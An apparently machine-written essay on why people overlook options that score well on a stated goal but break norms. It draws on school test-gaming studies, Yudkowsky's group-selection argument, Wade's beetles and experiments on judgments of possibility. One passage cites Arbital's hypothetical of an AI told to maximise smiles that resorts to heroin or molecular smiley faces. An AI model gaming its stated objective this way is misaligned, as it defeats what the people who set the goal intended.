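# Why people overlook norm-violating options that score highly on a stated objective

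## What it means to overlook an option

When people plan how to reach a goal, they choose among the few options that occur to them, which may not include the one that would serve the goal best. Decision-making researchers have mostly studied how people compare options, and much less how options come to mind. Some of the options that don't occur to people would score very well on the goal as stated but would break a moral rule, a social expectation or a custom.

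Suppose an education authority tells a school to raise the average test score of a class of 20 pupils, which is now 60. The teachers could tutor everyone, and if that adds 3 points to each pupil's score, the average rises to 63. They could also ask the five weakest pupils, who average 30, to stay at home on the day of the test. The class's scores total 1,200 and those five pupils contribute 150, so the other fifteen average (1,200 − 150) / 15 = 70. This raises the average by 10 points instead of 3, although no pupil has learned anything.

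Keeping pupils at home is easily the best option under the instruction as worded. Tutoring would have to add 10 points per pupil to match it. The average could rise even higher than 70, because it is highest when only the best pupil sits the test, so a planner who took the instruction literally would send the other nineteen home. Yet a staff meeting might well list only tutoring, practice papers, a better textbook and perhaps a free breakfast.

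### Objectives, norms and options

The instruction to raise the average is a *stated objective*, meaning the goal as literally worded, which is used to score the options. The authority presumably wanted the children to learn more, but that wish is not in the wording, so it doesn't affect the score.

*Norms* are the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community (Setman and Kelly, *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). A *norm-violating option* is a course of action that breaks such a rule, whether moral, social or customary, among the people doing the planning. To separate moral rules from conventions, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel asked children whether an act would still be wrong in another school, and whether it would still be wrong if the principal had no rule against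 it (*The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Most children said that hitting a classmate would be wrong in both cases and that chewing gum in class would be wrong in neither. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, a person follows a social norm on condition that enough others seem to follow it and seem to expect her to do the same (*Social Norms*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011).

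Keeping weak pupils away from a test probably breaks a moral rule by Turiel's standard, since most people would object to it in any school, even if the head teacher allowed it. Letting pupils chew gum to keep them alert would break only a custom. If a teacher had overlooked both options, the head's permission ought to be enough to bring the gum to mind, but not the exclusion. The boundary is less clear in practice, because Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025) found in *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide* that an authority's endorsement made a negligible difference to people's judgments, while participants judged even harmful acts more acceptable when they heard that a consensus supported them. A teacher who knows that every other school in town sends its weakest pupils home may stop seeing exclusion as breaking a moral rule.

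Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define options as mental representations of candidates for goal-directed action. A person can therefore have an option that is impossible, such as visiting a museum tomorrow if they don't know it will be closed. A possibility that nobody has thought of is, strictly, not yet an option for anyone, though most people would call it one. The definition also excludes idle imagining. A teacher who jokes about locking the weakest pupils in the gym has not generated an option unless the teacher starts to consider doing it.

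*Option generation* is the step in which such candidates come to mind. *Evaluation* is the next step, in which the planner compares those candidates and picks one. Kalis and colleagues drew this distinction by analysing concepts, and they do not claim that a separate mental faculty generates options; memory, perception and problem-solving may all contribute. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) later supported the distinction with nine experiments on 3,972 US residents. Philosophers usually start from a ready-made set of options, and their work on where the set comes from is still scarce, according to the conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026).

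A person's *consideration set*, a term from marketing research, consists of the few options they actually think of before choosing. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) describes it as a subset of the full menu, from which the person then chooses. These sets are small even for shoppers, who can see the full menu on the shelf. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) cites figures that Hauser and Wernerfelt published in 1990, in which shoppers considered an average of 3.9 brands of deodorant, 4.0 of coffee and 3.3 of frozen dinner. The teachers have no shelf to look at and must think of the options themselves. However carefully they weigh the options on their list, they cannot do better than the best one, and if that is tutoring they will get 63.

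### Four reasons for a missing option

Suppose four teachers each list the same three options: tutoring, practice papers and a new textbook. None of them lists keeping pupils at home, and each has a different reason.

One of them never thought of it. She took "raise the average" to mean "teach better" and considered only ways of teaching. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) write in *Option generation in decision making* that representing a problem too narrowly can limit the chance to evaluate promising options. She may also have considered options in order of preference and stopped before reaching any she would dislike. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, concluded from a review of research that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. Sending children home before a test is normally neither likely nor valuable.

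Another teacher briefly had the thought but dismissed it as impossible for a school, although five phone calls to parents might have been enough. Phillips and Cushman (2017) report in *A moralistic bias in our default representation of what is possible* that people tend by default to treat immoral or irrational actions as impossible, and that this tendency weakens when they reflect. The teacher did not reflect, and he never considered how the absences would affect the average.

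A third did ask. She calculated that the average would be 70, but decided it would be wrong to keep children out of a test to make the school look better, and rejected the idea. The fourth also saw the option, but didn't mention it because he assumed the authority was not asking for that sort of thing, just as someone asked how to lose weight quickly would not suggest amputation.

Only the teacher who never thought of the option and the teacher who dismissed it immediately have overlooked it. The other two know about it. One made a moral decision and the other interpreted a request, but neither was mistaken about what would raise the average.

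Instant dismissal counts as overlooking, even though the idea crossed the teacher's mind, because he judged it without examining what would follow from it, so its score played no part. The line between overlooking and rejecting is not always sharp. Kalis and colleagues argue that people usually have some evaluation of an option as soon as they think of it, and they distinguish the *intrinsic* value of an action, which is how pursuing it feels, from its *extrinsic* value, which is how far it serves a goal. Their example is running 10 kilometres in cold rain, which is miserable but may still be worth it to someone who wants to stay fit. Phoning parents to keep their children away has a low intrinsic value for most teachers and, for this objective, a very high extrinsic one. A bad feeling may lead the teacher to reject the idea before he considers its extrinsic value, in which case he has both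 rejected and overlooked it. A workable test for overlooking is whether the planner ever considered how the option would score.

### Telling the reasons apart

All four teachers wrote the same three items, and all four will go on to tutor, so neither their lists nor their later behavior would show which teacher had which reason. Finding out requires changing something about the situation, because we would then expect teachers with different reasons to react differently.

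| Why the option is missing | When a colleague names the option | When the authority adds that rule-breaking answers are welcome |
|---|---|---|
| It never came to mind | The teacher finds it new | It may still not occur to the teacher |
| The teacher dismissed it as not a real possibility | "We can't do that", then "I suppose we could" | It may appear, late and with hesitation |
| The teacher rejected it as wrong | The teacher knows it and can say what is wrong with it | It appears promptly, perhaps with a protest |
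| The teacher took the request to exclude it | The teacher knows it and thought the authority meant something else | It appears promptly |

These are idealised reactions. People misremember what they thought of, and some will claim, once they hear an idea, that they had it all along. So experimenters prefer to vary the conditions under which different people answer.

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) provides a good model from a problem with no moral content: why people improve things by adding parts when removing one would work better. Converse offered two possible explanations, as reported in officeinsight's *Research Design Connections*. Either people think of both kinds of change and discard more of the subtractive ones, or they never think of the subtractive ones. In one task, participants had to steady a wobbly Lego platform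 and could either pay for extra bricks or remove a single brick for free. According to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, 59 percent added bricks, compared with 39 percent of those who had read a reminder that removing pieces was free.

If the participants had already thought of removing a brick and disliked the idea, a reminder should have made little difference. But people may also take a reminder as permission, so it could persuade someone who had the idea and held back. Adams, Converse and colleagues also found that people were less likely to find the subtractive answer when they had one attempt instead of several, and when they were under a heavier mental load. These findings avoid the problem of permission, because extra attempts and a lighter load only make it easier to think.

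The worry about permission is much more serious when the option violates a norm. Telling a teacher to "remember that not everyone has to sit the test" hints at what the authority will tolerate. If she then lists the exclusion, it is hard to know whether the hint made her think of it or made her willing to mention it. Extra time and repeated attempts are less ambiguous, but they won't reveal what a teacher has decided to keep quiet about. To learn what such a teacher has withheld, an experimenter could promise anonymity or ask what an unscrupulous school would do. That question is itself a strong cue, so it has to come after she has finished her own list. To detect options that people dismiss instantly, researchers can compare people's quick judgments of what is possible with their considered ones.

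Asking the teachers to choose from a list that includes the exclusion would show how they evaluate it, but not whether they would have thought of it. Kalis and colleagues warn against this shortcut in general, because in their experiments people's behaviour and brain activity differed when they chose among options they had generated rather than options the experimenter supplied.

### Predicting what others will do

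The reason for the gap may hardly matter for what the teachers do, since the pupils sit the test in all four cases. But it matters a great deal to an official who must predict what schools will do once money depends on the average. An official who thinks the exclusion is wrong can still predict it, provided they write the option down first, and can make a rule about attendance. An official who left it out of a memo because it seemed outside the question can do the same if someone asks. An official who never thought of it will predict tutoring and an average of 63, and may mistake a result of 70 for a success.

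There is evidence that schools have excluded low scorers from tests in practice. Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* examined 41,803 incidents that each led Florida schools to suspend two students, over the four years around the introduction of a high-stakes test. Schools punished the lower-scoring student more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the test. In the University of Florida announcement *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006), Figlio described this as an attempt to "game the system". A spokeswoman for the state's education department told Education Week, in *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), that the tactic would no longer help because Florida had rewarded improvement rather than overall performance since 2002. But a school rewarded for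 its students' average gain can still benefit by keeping away those who have gained least, so anyone who changes an objective has to search again for norm-violating options.

Publicly funded schools in Chile can win teacher bonuses or face closure based on their results in a national test. In *Beyond Exclusion*, Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet (2026) compared attendance on test days with attendance in grades that were not taking the test. In each year from 2013 to 2015, attendance fell by 6 to 8 percentage points among second graders in the bottom tenth of their class and rose by 2 or 3 points among those in the top tenth. Across all second graders it rose by at most one point, so an official who looked only at the total would have seen nothing wrong. The drop had faded by sixth grade. A trial version of the test that carried no consequences had no such effect, which is evidence against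 the idea that weak pupils stay home because they are nervous.

Bennett and colleagues forecast each school's attendance for an ordinary day and compared it with the actual figure. By that measure, about 20 percent of the schools in their sample appeared to be acting strategically, though none of this proves that any particular school told a child to stay away. Those schools were three times as likely as the rest to be at risk of closure. At the remaining 80 percent or so, the staff may never have thought of keeping children away, may have assumed that no school could do it, may have thought it shameful, or may have understood that the ministry wanted something else. Their attendance records would look the same in every case.

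## The argument that people search in the order of their own preferences

The teacher who never thought of keeping weak pupils at home may have considered options in order of preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, made a similar argument in a blog post about a mistake in biology.

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked readers to imagine belonging to a tribe that will soon run short of resources. A member might propose that no couple have more than one child. He wrote that it would not even occur to the member that everyone could have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat each other's children, especially the girls. Insects in a laboratory had evolved to do roughly that, though some biologists would have expected something closer to birth control.

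### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly every practical problem has a very large number of possible solutions.
2. An efficient mind goes straight to solutions that rank high in its own preferences, and never forms most of the low-ranking ones.
3. No option is high-ranking or low-ranking in itself. Its rank depends on the person or process that does the ranking.
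4. So people who use their own search to work out what another process will produce will miss options that rank low for them and high for that process.

In the school example, 20 pupils allow 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible lists of who sits the test, not counting different ways of teaching. No head teacher could consider them all, and almost all of them are pointless or cruel. Yudkowsky's own examples of solutions that nobody wastes time on are hopping everywhere on one leg and chewing off one's toes.

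Those examples are a little too easy, because hopping on one leg wouldn't help a hungry tribe whatever its members cared about. Eating children would reduce the number of mouths to feed, and it ranks low only for people who care about something besides that number. The argument depends on cases like this, where an option does well on the stated objective and badly on everything else the searcher wants. A teacher who searched only for ways to raise the average would quickly think of the exclusion. On Yudkowsky's account, she overlooks it because she is fond of her pupils and has her own idea of what a school is for.

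This kind of search works well when she is choosing for herself, since she would have rejected the missing option anyway, but it fails when she has to predict what another school will do. Yudkowsky describes optimism as a general form of the same error, in which people rank the possible outcomes by their own preferences and the top-ranked outcome somehow becomes their prediction.

He is less clear about how strong the effect is. In some sentences he writes that the brain never generates poor solutions, and in others that it only searches in a certain order. If only the order matters, a teacher who has to produce thirty ideas should eventually get to the exclusion, whereas extra time won't help if her mind never forms such options. He also leaves open how a mind could skip an option because it is bad without first looking at it. It would need some quick sign of quality, and psychologists have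 since proposed that it uses a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action has generally been.

### The chess player's problem

Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI safety, later restated the argument in *Missing the weird alternative* and included an objection that Yudkowsky's post did not address. Chess players regularly find their opponents' best moves, which they could not do if people could search only by their own preferences, since an opponent's best move is the one a player least wants to see.

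According to Arbital, people can find options they would otherwise overlook by deliberately taking an opponent's point of view, which turns the filter off. People may fail to take this step, or may be able to take it only for certain goals. They can easily imagine an opponent who wants to win or an enemy who wants to kill out of hatred, but wanting smiles and nothing else is much harder to imagine. Arbital's main example is someone who proposes programming an AI to produce smiles, assuming that it would make people happy. Regular doses of heroin would produce more smiles than ordinary happiness does, and so would turning all available matter into tiny molecular smiley faces.

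This answer preserves the argument but changes it considerably. Preferences now determine only what comes to mind when someone fails to adopt the other goal, and the failure itself needs a separate explanation. The official who predicts tutoring may find it easy to think of unpleasant things but may never have asked what a school would do if it cared only about the average.

Arbital also suggests a simpler mistake, which is to notice that tutoring raises the average and conclude that a school trying to raise the average will tutor. The school will tutor only if nothing else raises the average more. A person who makes this mistake stops searching after finding one helpful option. The mistake has nothing to do with morality, and it would produce an equally short list of ways for a school to cut its heating bill. Arbital considers this explanation a good fit for the people it describes, who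 seem not to have searched at all, rather than to have searched and found nothing.

Molecular smiley faces break no familiar moral rule, but people have little experience solving problems with tiny molecular objects. So the example meant to show the effect of preferences could equally show that people overlook options unlike anything they have done before.

### Arguing that a favourite plan serves every goal

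Yudkowsky doubted that overlooking options could be the full explanation. He wrote that when someone tells a biologist that evolution doesn't work the way a person would, the biologist keeps his conclusion and finds a reason why natural selection ought to produce the same result.

Yudkowsky had described this habit in his November 2007 essay *Fake Optimization Criteria*. He wrote that people have a knack for arguing that practically any goal implies practically any action. An Inquisitor could explain why God's infinite love for His children requires burning some of them at the stake. Someone who believes that everyone should have a laptop could spend $1 million on a gem-studded one for himself, although the same money would provide 5,000 cheap ones, and would no doubt have an argument for doing so.

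He traced the habit to prehistoric politics. People who could persuade the tribe that executing a rival, whom he calls Uglak, was for the tribe's own good left descendants, while the rival did not. Because people argue better for what they believe, they also evolved to believe that other people's goals favour their own plans. Michael Vassar, commenting on the 2008 post, doubted this last step. His impression of the research on deception was that most people detect lies at about chance level. If so, a liar would have gained little by coming to believe the lie. The habit could be real even if this account of its origin is wrong.

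Suppose a colleague suggests the exclusion to a teacher who strongly prefers tutoring. She might answer that it would upset the remaining pupils, who would then do worse, so the average would fall. She has now considered how the option would score, so she is not overlooking it in the sense used so far, but she has misjudged the score in the direction that suits her. The five absences would lower the average only if the other fifteen pupils dropped from 70 to below 60, and she has no reason to expect that.

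Rationalisation can also cause an omission, because someone who already has a convenient plan and an argument for it has little reason to look for a better one. Arbital uses people's reactions to tell the processes apart. If people had merely failed to think of the option, they should change their minds soon after hearing it, but Arbital reports much more resistance. Its evidence comes from arguments about AI, with no counts or comparison group, and people resist correction for many other reasons.

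In ordinary life it is hard to show that someone is rationalising, because nobody knows exactly what would best serve a goal such as "the good of the country". Yudkowsky therefore turned to biology, where natural selection has a known criterion, reproductive success, and its results don't depend on anyone's politics or affections. He could then compare what biologists expected with what evolved.

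### Foxes that limit their families

The biologists included V. C. Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist who in 1962 explained many animal behaviours by *group selection*, the survival of some groups at the expense of others. In Yudkowsky's account, Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators would restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. On this view, groups of foxes that bred too freely would run out of food and collapse, and groups that held back would survive and colonise the empty territory, spreading the genes for restraint.

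But in the meantime, restrained foxes become rarer within each group. Suppose half the foxes restrain themselves and raise two surviving cubs each, while the other half raise four. If cubs take after their parents, restrained foxes make up a third of the next generation and a fifth of the one after. Groups would have to crash and be replaced by restrained colonists fast enough to make up for this loss.

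That can happen only in special circumstances. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists small groups of close relatives, very little migration between them, and the complete extinction of groups that fail. These conditions seem so rare that most biologists consider this an unlikely route to cooperation, though they still debate it.

### What Wade's beetles did

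Michael Wade created such conditions in his laboratory using separate populations of the red flour beetle (Wade 1976, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*). Every 37 days he selected among the populations by their number of adults, favouring those with the most in one treatment and those with the fewest in another. He also kept control populations without selecting between groups.

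The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to near 50, although nobody was selecting for small groups. After nine rounds of selection, or about eleven months, groups in the large-size treatment averaged 178 beetles and those in the small-size treatment averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

Competition among individuals was evidently already reducing the number of beetles, and selecting small groups reduced it further. Selecting large groups worked against that competition and still left more than three times as many beetles as in the controls. Donohue (2003) cites Wade's longer 1977 paper on group selection as evidence that a population can respond to selection among individuals and among groups at the same time.

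Yudkowsky is therefore too dismissive when he calls it "very nearly mathematically impossible" for group selection to overcome individual selection. It did so in Wade's large groups, under conditions that he imposed. Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, later reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every one, according to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, whose author advocates the theory. According to lecture notes from the University of Utah, most biologists doubt that group selection matters much in nature, but in flour beetles it was stronger than the mathematical models predict.

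None of this weakens Yudkowsky's main point about how the beetles' numbers fell. He wrote that adults adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than evolving to restrain their breeding. The edited version, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* on Read the Sequences, cites Wade's 1976 paper for the claim about cannibalism.

Wade's abstract supports only part of this. He attributed the differences between treatments partly to changes in cannibalism and partly to changes in fecundity, the number of offspring the beetles produce. If beetles in the small groups became less fertile, something resembling restrained breeding did evolve alongside the cannibalism. The contrast between what the biologists hoped for and what happened is less clear-cut than in the essay.

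The abstract doesn't give the sex of the victims, so the claim about female larvae is unconfirmed. The claim is also puzzling in theory, because Wade selected on the number of adults, and eating a male larva lowers that number exactly as much as eating a female one, unless the females would have had time to breed before the count. Flinn and Campbell did find a sex difference among the red flour beetles doing the eating. Over four days, adult females ate seven eggs and adult males ate two. Yudkowsky may have confused the sex of the eaters with the sex of the victims, though this is only a guess. The argument doesn't need the phrase about females, although the tribe in his thought experiment loses its most shocking detail without it.

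### Why the biologists missed cannibalism

Yudkowsky thinks the biologists thought only of restraint because they found it appealing and found cannibalism repellent. He offers no evidence of what any of them considered while working, and there are other plausible reasons they might have overlooked cannibalism.

They may have been following the theory of their day. According to the Wikipedia article *Group selection*, biologists at the time largely took it for granted. Richard Dawkins wrote that Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, was so used to thinking about the good of the species that he didn't realise his views contradicted orthodox Darwinism. A biologist trained in that tradition would predict restraint whether or not he found it attractive.

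They were also working on a different problem. Wynne-Edwards wanted to explain how animals avoid exhausting their food, while Wade bred beetles only for their numbers. A reader called Wiseman pointed out under Yudkowsky's post that a population that stays small through cannibalism still spares its prey. Cannibalism was therefore a possible answer to Wynne-Edwards's question too, but the objective "have as few adults as possible on day 37" makes it stand out, and nobody had set him that objective.

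Another reader, Marcio, complained that Yudkowsky was predicting the theory's downfall in hindsight. Yudkowsky wrote 32 years after the experiment, and cannibalism looks obvious to anyone who already knows the result. But it may also have looked fairly obvious to some people beforehand. By 1968 ecologists were publishing research on how flour beetles keep their own numbers down by cannibalism, so someone who worked with these beetles could easily have suggested it, and had more reason to than someone thinking about foxes.

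If the same biologists also missed harmless ways for a group to stay small, such as having young that take longer to mature, their feelings about cannibalism can't be the explanation. I know of no record that shows whether they did.

### Brutal solutions that people did find

A reader called J Thomas objected that people facing scarcity had found the other approach. He said they enslaved their neighbours and put them to work for the masters' children, sometimes castrated the men, and left surplus infants outside to die. He guessed that Yudkowsky had assumed human groups would look for something fair to everyone because he was a good man himself, and so had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings".

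Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed that eating the girls would not occur to his reader and had not occurred to the group selectionists, not that no human would think of such things. He added that the error could just as easily be "1st-World-o-morphism".

The reply makes the argument more precise by implying that people with different preferences will overlook different options. A slave owner would think of castration early because it suited him. But "First World" describes a society and its customs, and people who share customs share a sense of what is normal. Thomas's examples can't show whether the slave owner searched in the order of his preferences or did what slave owners around him did.

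Another reader, tlhonmey, thought that low-ranking solutions come to mind very often and that people usually discard them without comment. His example was *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire recommending that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. The example fits Yudkowsky's argument quite well, because Swift was looking for something monstrous, and a horrifying option is easy to find when its horror is the reason to want it. The suggestion that people silently discard such solutions is harder to answer, because a biologist who briefly thought of cannibalism and dropped it would have left the same published work as one who never thought of it.

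### Asking what is fitting

This argument assumes that people already have a ranking of their options. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people mostly don't need one. In their model, a person responds to a situation in the way their culture and experience make likely, much as a large language model continues a text in the way its training makes likely.

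Someone who reasons as economics textbooks describe asks, in order, what the options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. Someone who reasons about appropriateness asks first what kind of situation this is, then what kind of person they are, and then what such a person does in it. According to this theory, the second sequence guides most social behaviour, usually without conscious thought.

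In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she eats the banana. If there were a plate instead of the banana, Alice would not consider eating it. She wouldn't need a rule against it, because nothing she has learned about plates suggests eating them. Similarly, a teacher may not consider sending pupils home before a test, because it isn't among the things she knows teachers do when results are poor.

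Leibo and colleagues cite research as evidence that norms work automatically. In that research, a heavier mental load interfered with uncommon utilitarian judgments, which accept a harm for the sake of a better total outcome, but not with quick, intuitive responses. This finding fits the preference account equally well, because people under a heavier mental load would also stop at the first option they liked.

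The theory explains better than Yudkowsky's why intelligent people miss options even when they deliberate. A teacher can list her options and carefully estimate the result of each, but the list still comes from her sense of what teachers do. Leibo and colleagues regard weighing consequences as a practice that people learn to use where it is appropriate. Clients expect a tax adviser to look for anything that lowers the bill, so the adviser finds the kind of loopholes that the same person might never think of when helping at a school fair.

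The pattern-completion theory is difficult to refute. Its proponents accept that incentives affect behaviour, and claim that pattern completion can explain everything rewards and preferences can, only more simply. If bonuses lead schools to send weak pupils home, proponents can say the schools have learned what schools in that position do. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would have to change a person's role or situation without changing their preferences, but a new role often changes what people want.

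### Acts that good people do not consider

Some philosophers would say that the teacher who never thinks of the exclusion has nothing to correct. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described people who find certain acts unthinkable and would consider it dishonourable even to treat them as options. He later discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man first reflects that morality permits him to save her, he has had "one thought too many".

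Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) describes a more limited idea, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one example, Ann hears late in the evening about an investment that she must accept by midnight. She declines, whatever the investment's merits, because she is too tired to trust her judgment. She can still think about those merits. Similarly, a head teacher who treated the rule against excluding pupils as an exclusionary reason could still work out that excluding them would raise the average to 70.

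Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people have a practical reason to ignore some options. Their time is limited, and their existing plans help by ruling out whatever is incompatible with them. For example, a school that has arranged for every pupil to sit the test doesn't need to reconsider that decision each morning.

These arguments are about how to act. They are persuasive for the teacher, but they don't help the official who has to predict what other schools will do.

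### Predictions that separate the explanations

Two other explanations need no new theory. People may start from familiar solutions and adapt them, as tlhonmey also suggested, or they may know of the option but interpret the request as excluding it. More than one explanation can apply to the same teacher, so each prediction below assumes an experimenter changes one factor and holds the others constant.

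| Explanation | Why the option is missing | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Own preferences | The search reaches first, or only, what the person would like | Among people with the same role, knowledge and instructions, those who mind the violation least think of it soonest |
| Rationalisation | The person already has a favourite plan and argues that it serves the goal best | After hearing the option, people with a favourite plan underestimate its score, and people without one do not |
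| Appropriateness | The person asks what someone like them does in such a situation | The same person finds the option when given a role in which looking for it is normal, although they dislike it as much as before |
| Familiarity | The person adapts solutions they have used or seen | People miss unfamiliar options that break no norm just as often, and readily list violations they have often seen |
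| Difficulty with another's goal | The person never works out what someone with only that goal would do | People find the option when the goal is their own and miss it when predicting someone whose goal they do not share |
| Understood exclusion | The person thinks of the option and takes the request to rule it out | Asked afterwards what they left out, people name the option at once |

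## Experiments on what people judge to be possible

The teacher who dismisses the exclusion by saying "we can't do that" is wrong about what a school can do. Psychologists study such mistakes by asking people whether an action is possible and giving some of them almost no time to answer. They use the hurried answers to estimate a person's *default representation of possibility*, meaning what the person treats as possible before reflecting. If this default leaves out norm-violating options, a planner could overlook one even after a colleague has named it.

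Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman, then both psychologists at Harvard, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017) reports three studies.

### The stranded traveller

In one of their stories, Josh is on his way to catch a flight for a hunting safari in Africa when his car breaks down on the highway, near a busy intersection. Participants judged whether it would be possible for him to do various things. Across all the stories there were 144 such events in five classes, and Phillips (2017) gives an example of each class from Josh's story:

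| Class of event | What Josh might do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hail a taxi at the intersection |
| Improbable | Fix his car by banging on it |
| Physically impossible | Teleport himself to the airport |
| Immoral | Sneak onto public transportation |
| Irrational | Sell his car for a ride to the airport |

The participants all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Half of them had to answer within 1.5 seconds. The researchers told the other half to wait at least that long, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017).

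Time pressure made no real difference to judgments of ordinary actions, which people called possible either way. Inside Science reported that people also generally rated feats such as teleporting as impossible however long they had. But time pressure made a large difference to judgments of immoral actions. According to the Harvard Gazette, participants with time to reflect called a quarter of these actions impossible, while hurried participants called as many as half impossible.

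Phillips's own summary, in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, differs slightly. He wrote that hurried participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 percent of the time, and that participants who reflected rarely did. Combining the two kinds of action would lower the hurried figure, because the effect was smaller for irrational actions. The figure of a quarter for participants who reflected is harder to reconcile with "rarely". On either account, at least half of the hurried answers about immoral actions were still "possible".

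One of Josh's five options is to sell his car in exchange for a ride. If the stated objective is to catch the flight, this works as well as a taxi. It is a terrible idea only because Josh presumably wants to keep his car. It breaks no moral rule, so the hurried participants who called it impossible can't have been reacting to immorality. Their answers fit the idea that people filter options by their preferences, including moral ones.

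### "Could", "might" and "was forced to"

People use the word "possible" loosely, so Phillips and Cushman varied the question in their second study. Different participants judged what a person in the story *could*, *might* or *may* do, among other wordings. Phillips reports a similar pattern for these words.

Time pressure also made people's answers to the different questions more alike. For each action, the researchers compared the share of people who said that Josh could do it with the share who said that he ought to. People with time to think separate the two questions, since Josh could sneak onto a train even though he ought not to. Hurried participants separated them less, and their answers to all the questions correlated more closely with answers about what someone ought to do.

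The third study was about judgments that depend on possibility without mentioning it, such as whether somebody was forced to act. Mandelkern and Phillips describe an earlier experiment about a captain who throws something overboard to keep his ship afloat. Participants were much more willing to say he was forced to do it when he threw out cargo than when he threw out passengers. A person is forced to do something when there is no real alternative, so participants apparently saw refusing to throw people into the sea as a real alternative, but not keeping the cargo and letting the ship sink.

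Phillips and Cushman asked whether judgments such as whether a captain was forced to act follow people's hurried answers about possibility or their reflective ones. According to Phillips, the evidence "overwhelmingly" favoured the hurried ones. This may be the most important of the three results, because people rarely plan under a 1.5-second deadline. If people draw on the same defaults in these judgments, the defaults are not merely a product of time pressure.

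Disapproval of the captain's act could instead explain the match. People may refuse to say that he was forced to drown his passengers because that would excuse him. If disapproval also affects their hurried judgments of what was possible, the two kinds of judgment will agree even though neither depends on the other.

### Repeating the experiment

Hanne Watkins and Mark Brandt (2019) repeated the experiment in *The moral landscape of war* and found the effect again. Their study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data, making a failed replication harder to hide. The effect varied with how immoral the action was, and they gave killing a person and torturing a child as examples of different degrees. It would not vary in this way if a default removed every forbidden act.

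They then set the stories in a war. In war it is permissible to kill combatants but not other people, so they expected the setting to change what participants treated as possible by default. The setting did not have the effect they expected.

One explanation is that people use a cached value. Killing has been terrible in nearly every situation they know about, and a second and a half may be too short to replace that estimate with one that suits a battlefield. If so, when an authority tells a school "anything goes this year", the teachers probably won't see the exclusion as a real possibility straight away. But readers who have never been to war may have disapproved of killing combatants even where the rules of war permit it, in which case the battlefield setting did not change the norm they applied.

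Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022) studied the effect again in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, using more material, with 12 stories and 20 possible actions for each. In one story, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. The ordinary option is to serve ice cream instead, but she could also discover a nut-free cake in the house, zap the nuts out of her cake, lie that it is nut-free, or postpone the party for a month.

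The 192 participants judged whether the actions were possible, and haste again made them more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible. The shift was almost as strong for the irrational actions (t = 5.3), which harm nobody else, as for the immoral ones (t = 5.9).

Before this experiment, Acierno and colleagues asked 240 other people to rate the actions, to check that each belonged in its class. These raters found the immoral actions more immoral than any others, but also almost as improbable as the actions meant to be improbable. The small difference in improbability could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). Lying about the nuts seemed to people both wrong and unlikely, because mothers in stories about birthday parties rarely do it.

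This makes it hard to say which of the two qualities leads people to answer "impossible" when hurried. Participants may leave out the lie because they dislike it or because they don't expect it from someone like Emily. The first reason would support the preference account, and the second would support the appropriateness account, in which people ask what someone in that position does. Testing acts that are wrong but common, such as driving a little over the speed limit, would help separate the two explanations. If hurried people readily call speeding possible, then wrongness alone isn't enough to exclude an option.

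Phillips worked on both this replication and the original, so Watkins and Brandt's result is the better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one research group. The participants in this replication were English speakers in the United States. Neither this experiment nor Watkins and Brandt's shows how people would answer in a society with very different norms, where the appropriateness account would predict a different set of "impossible" acts.

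### Children who think that stealing takes magic

Young children call many immoral acts impossible even without having to answer quickly, as adults must before they do the same. Acierno and colleagues summarise two studies of this, one by Andrew Shtulman and Phillips from 2018 and an unpublished one by Phillips and Paul Bloom. Children aged three to five judged that actions such as stealing were impossible and would require magic. They made this judgement about as often for these actions as for events that break the laws of physics.

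A child asked "Can he steal the toy?" may well take it to mean "Is he allowed to?" and correctly answer no. Asking whether stealing would take magic helps avoid this ambiguity, because nobody needs magic to do something that is merely forbidden. Children who say it would take magic therefore seem to mean that stealing can't happen, though some may only be agreeing with whatever sounds most disapproving.

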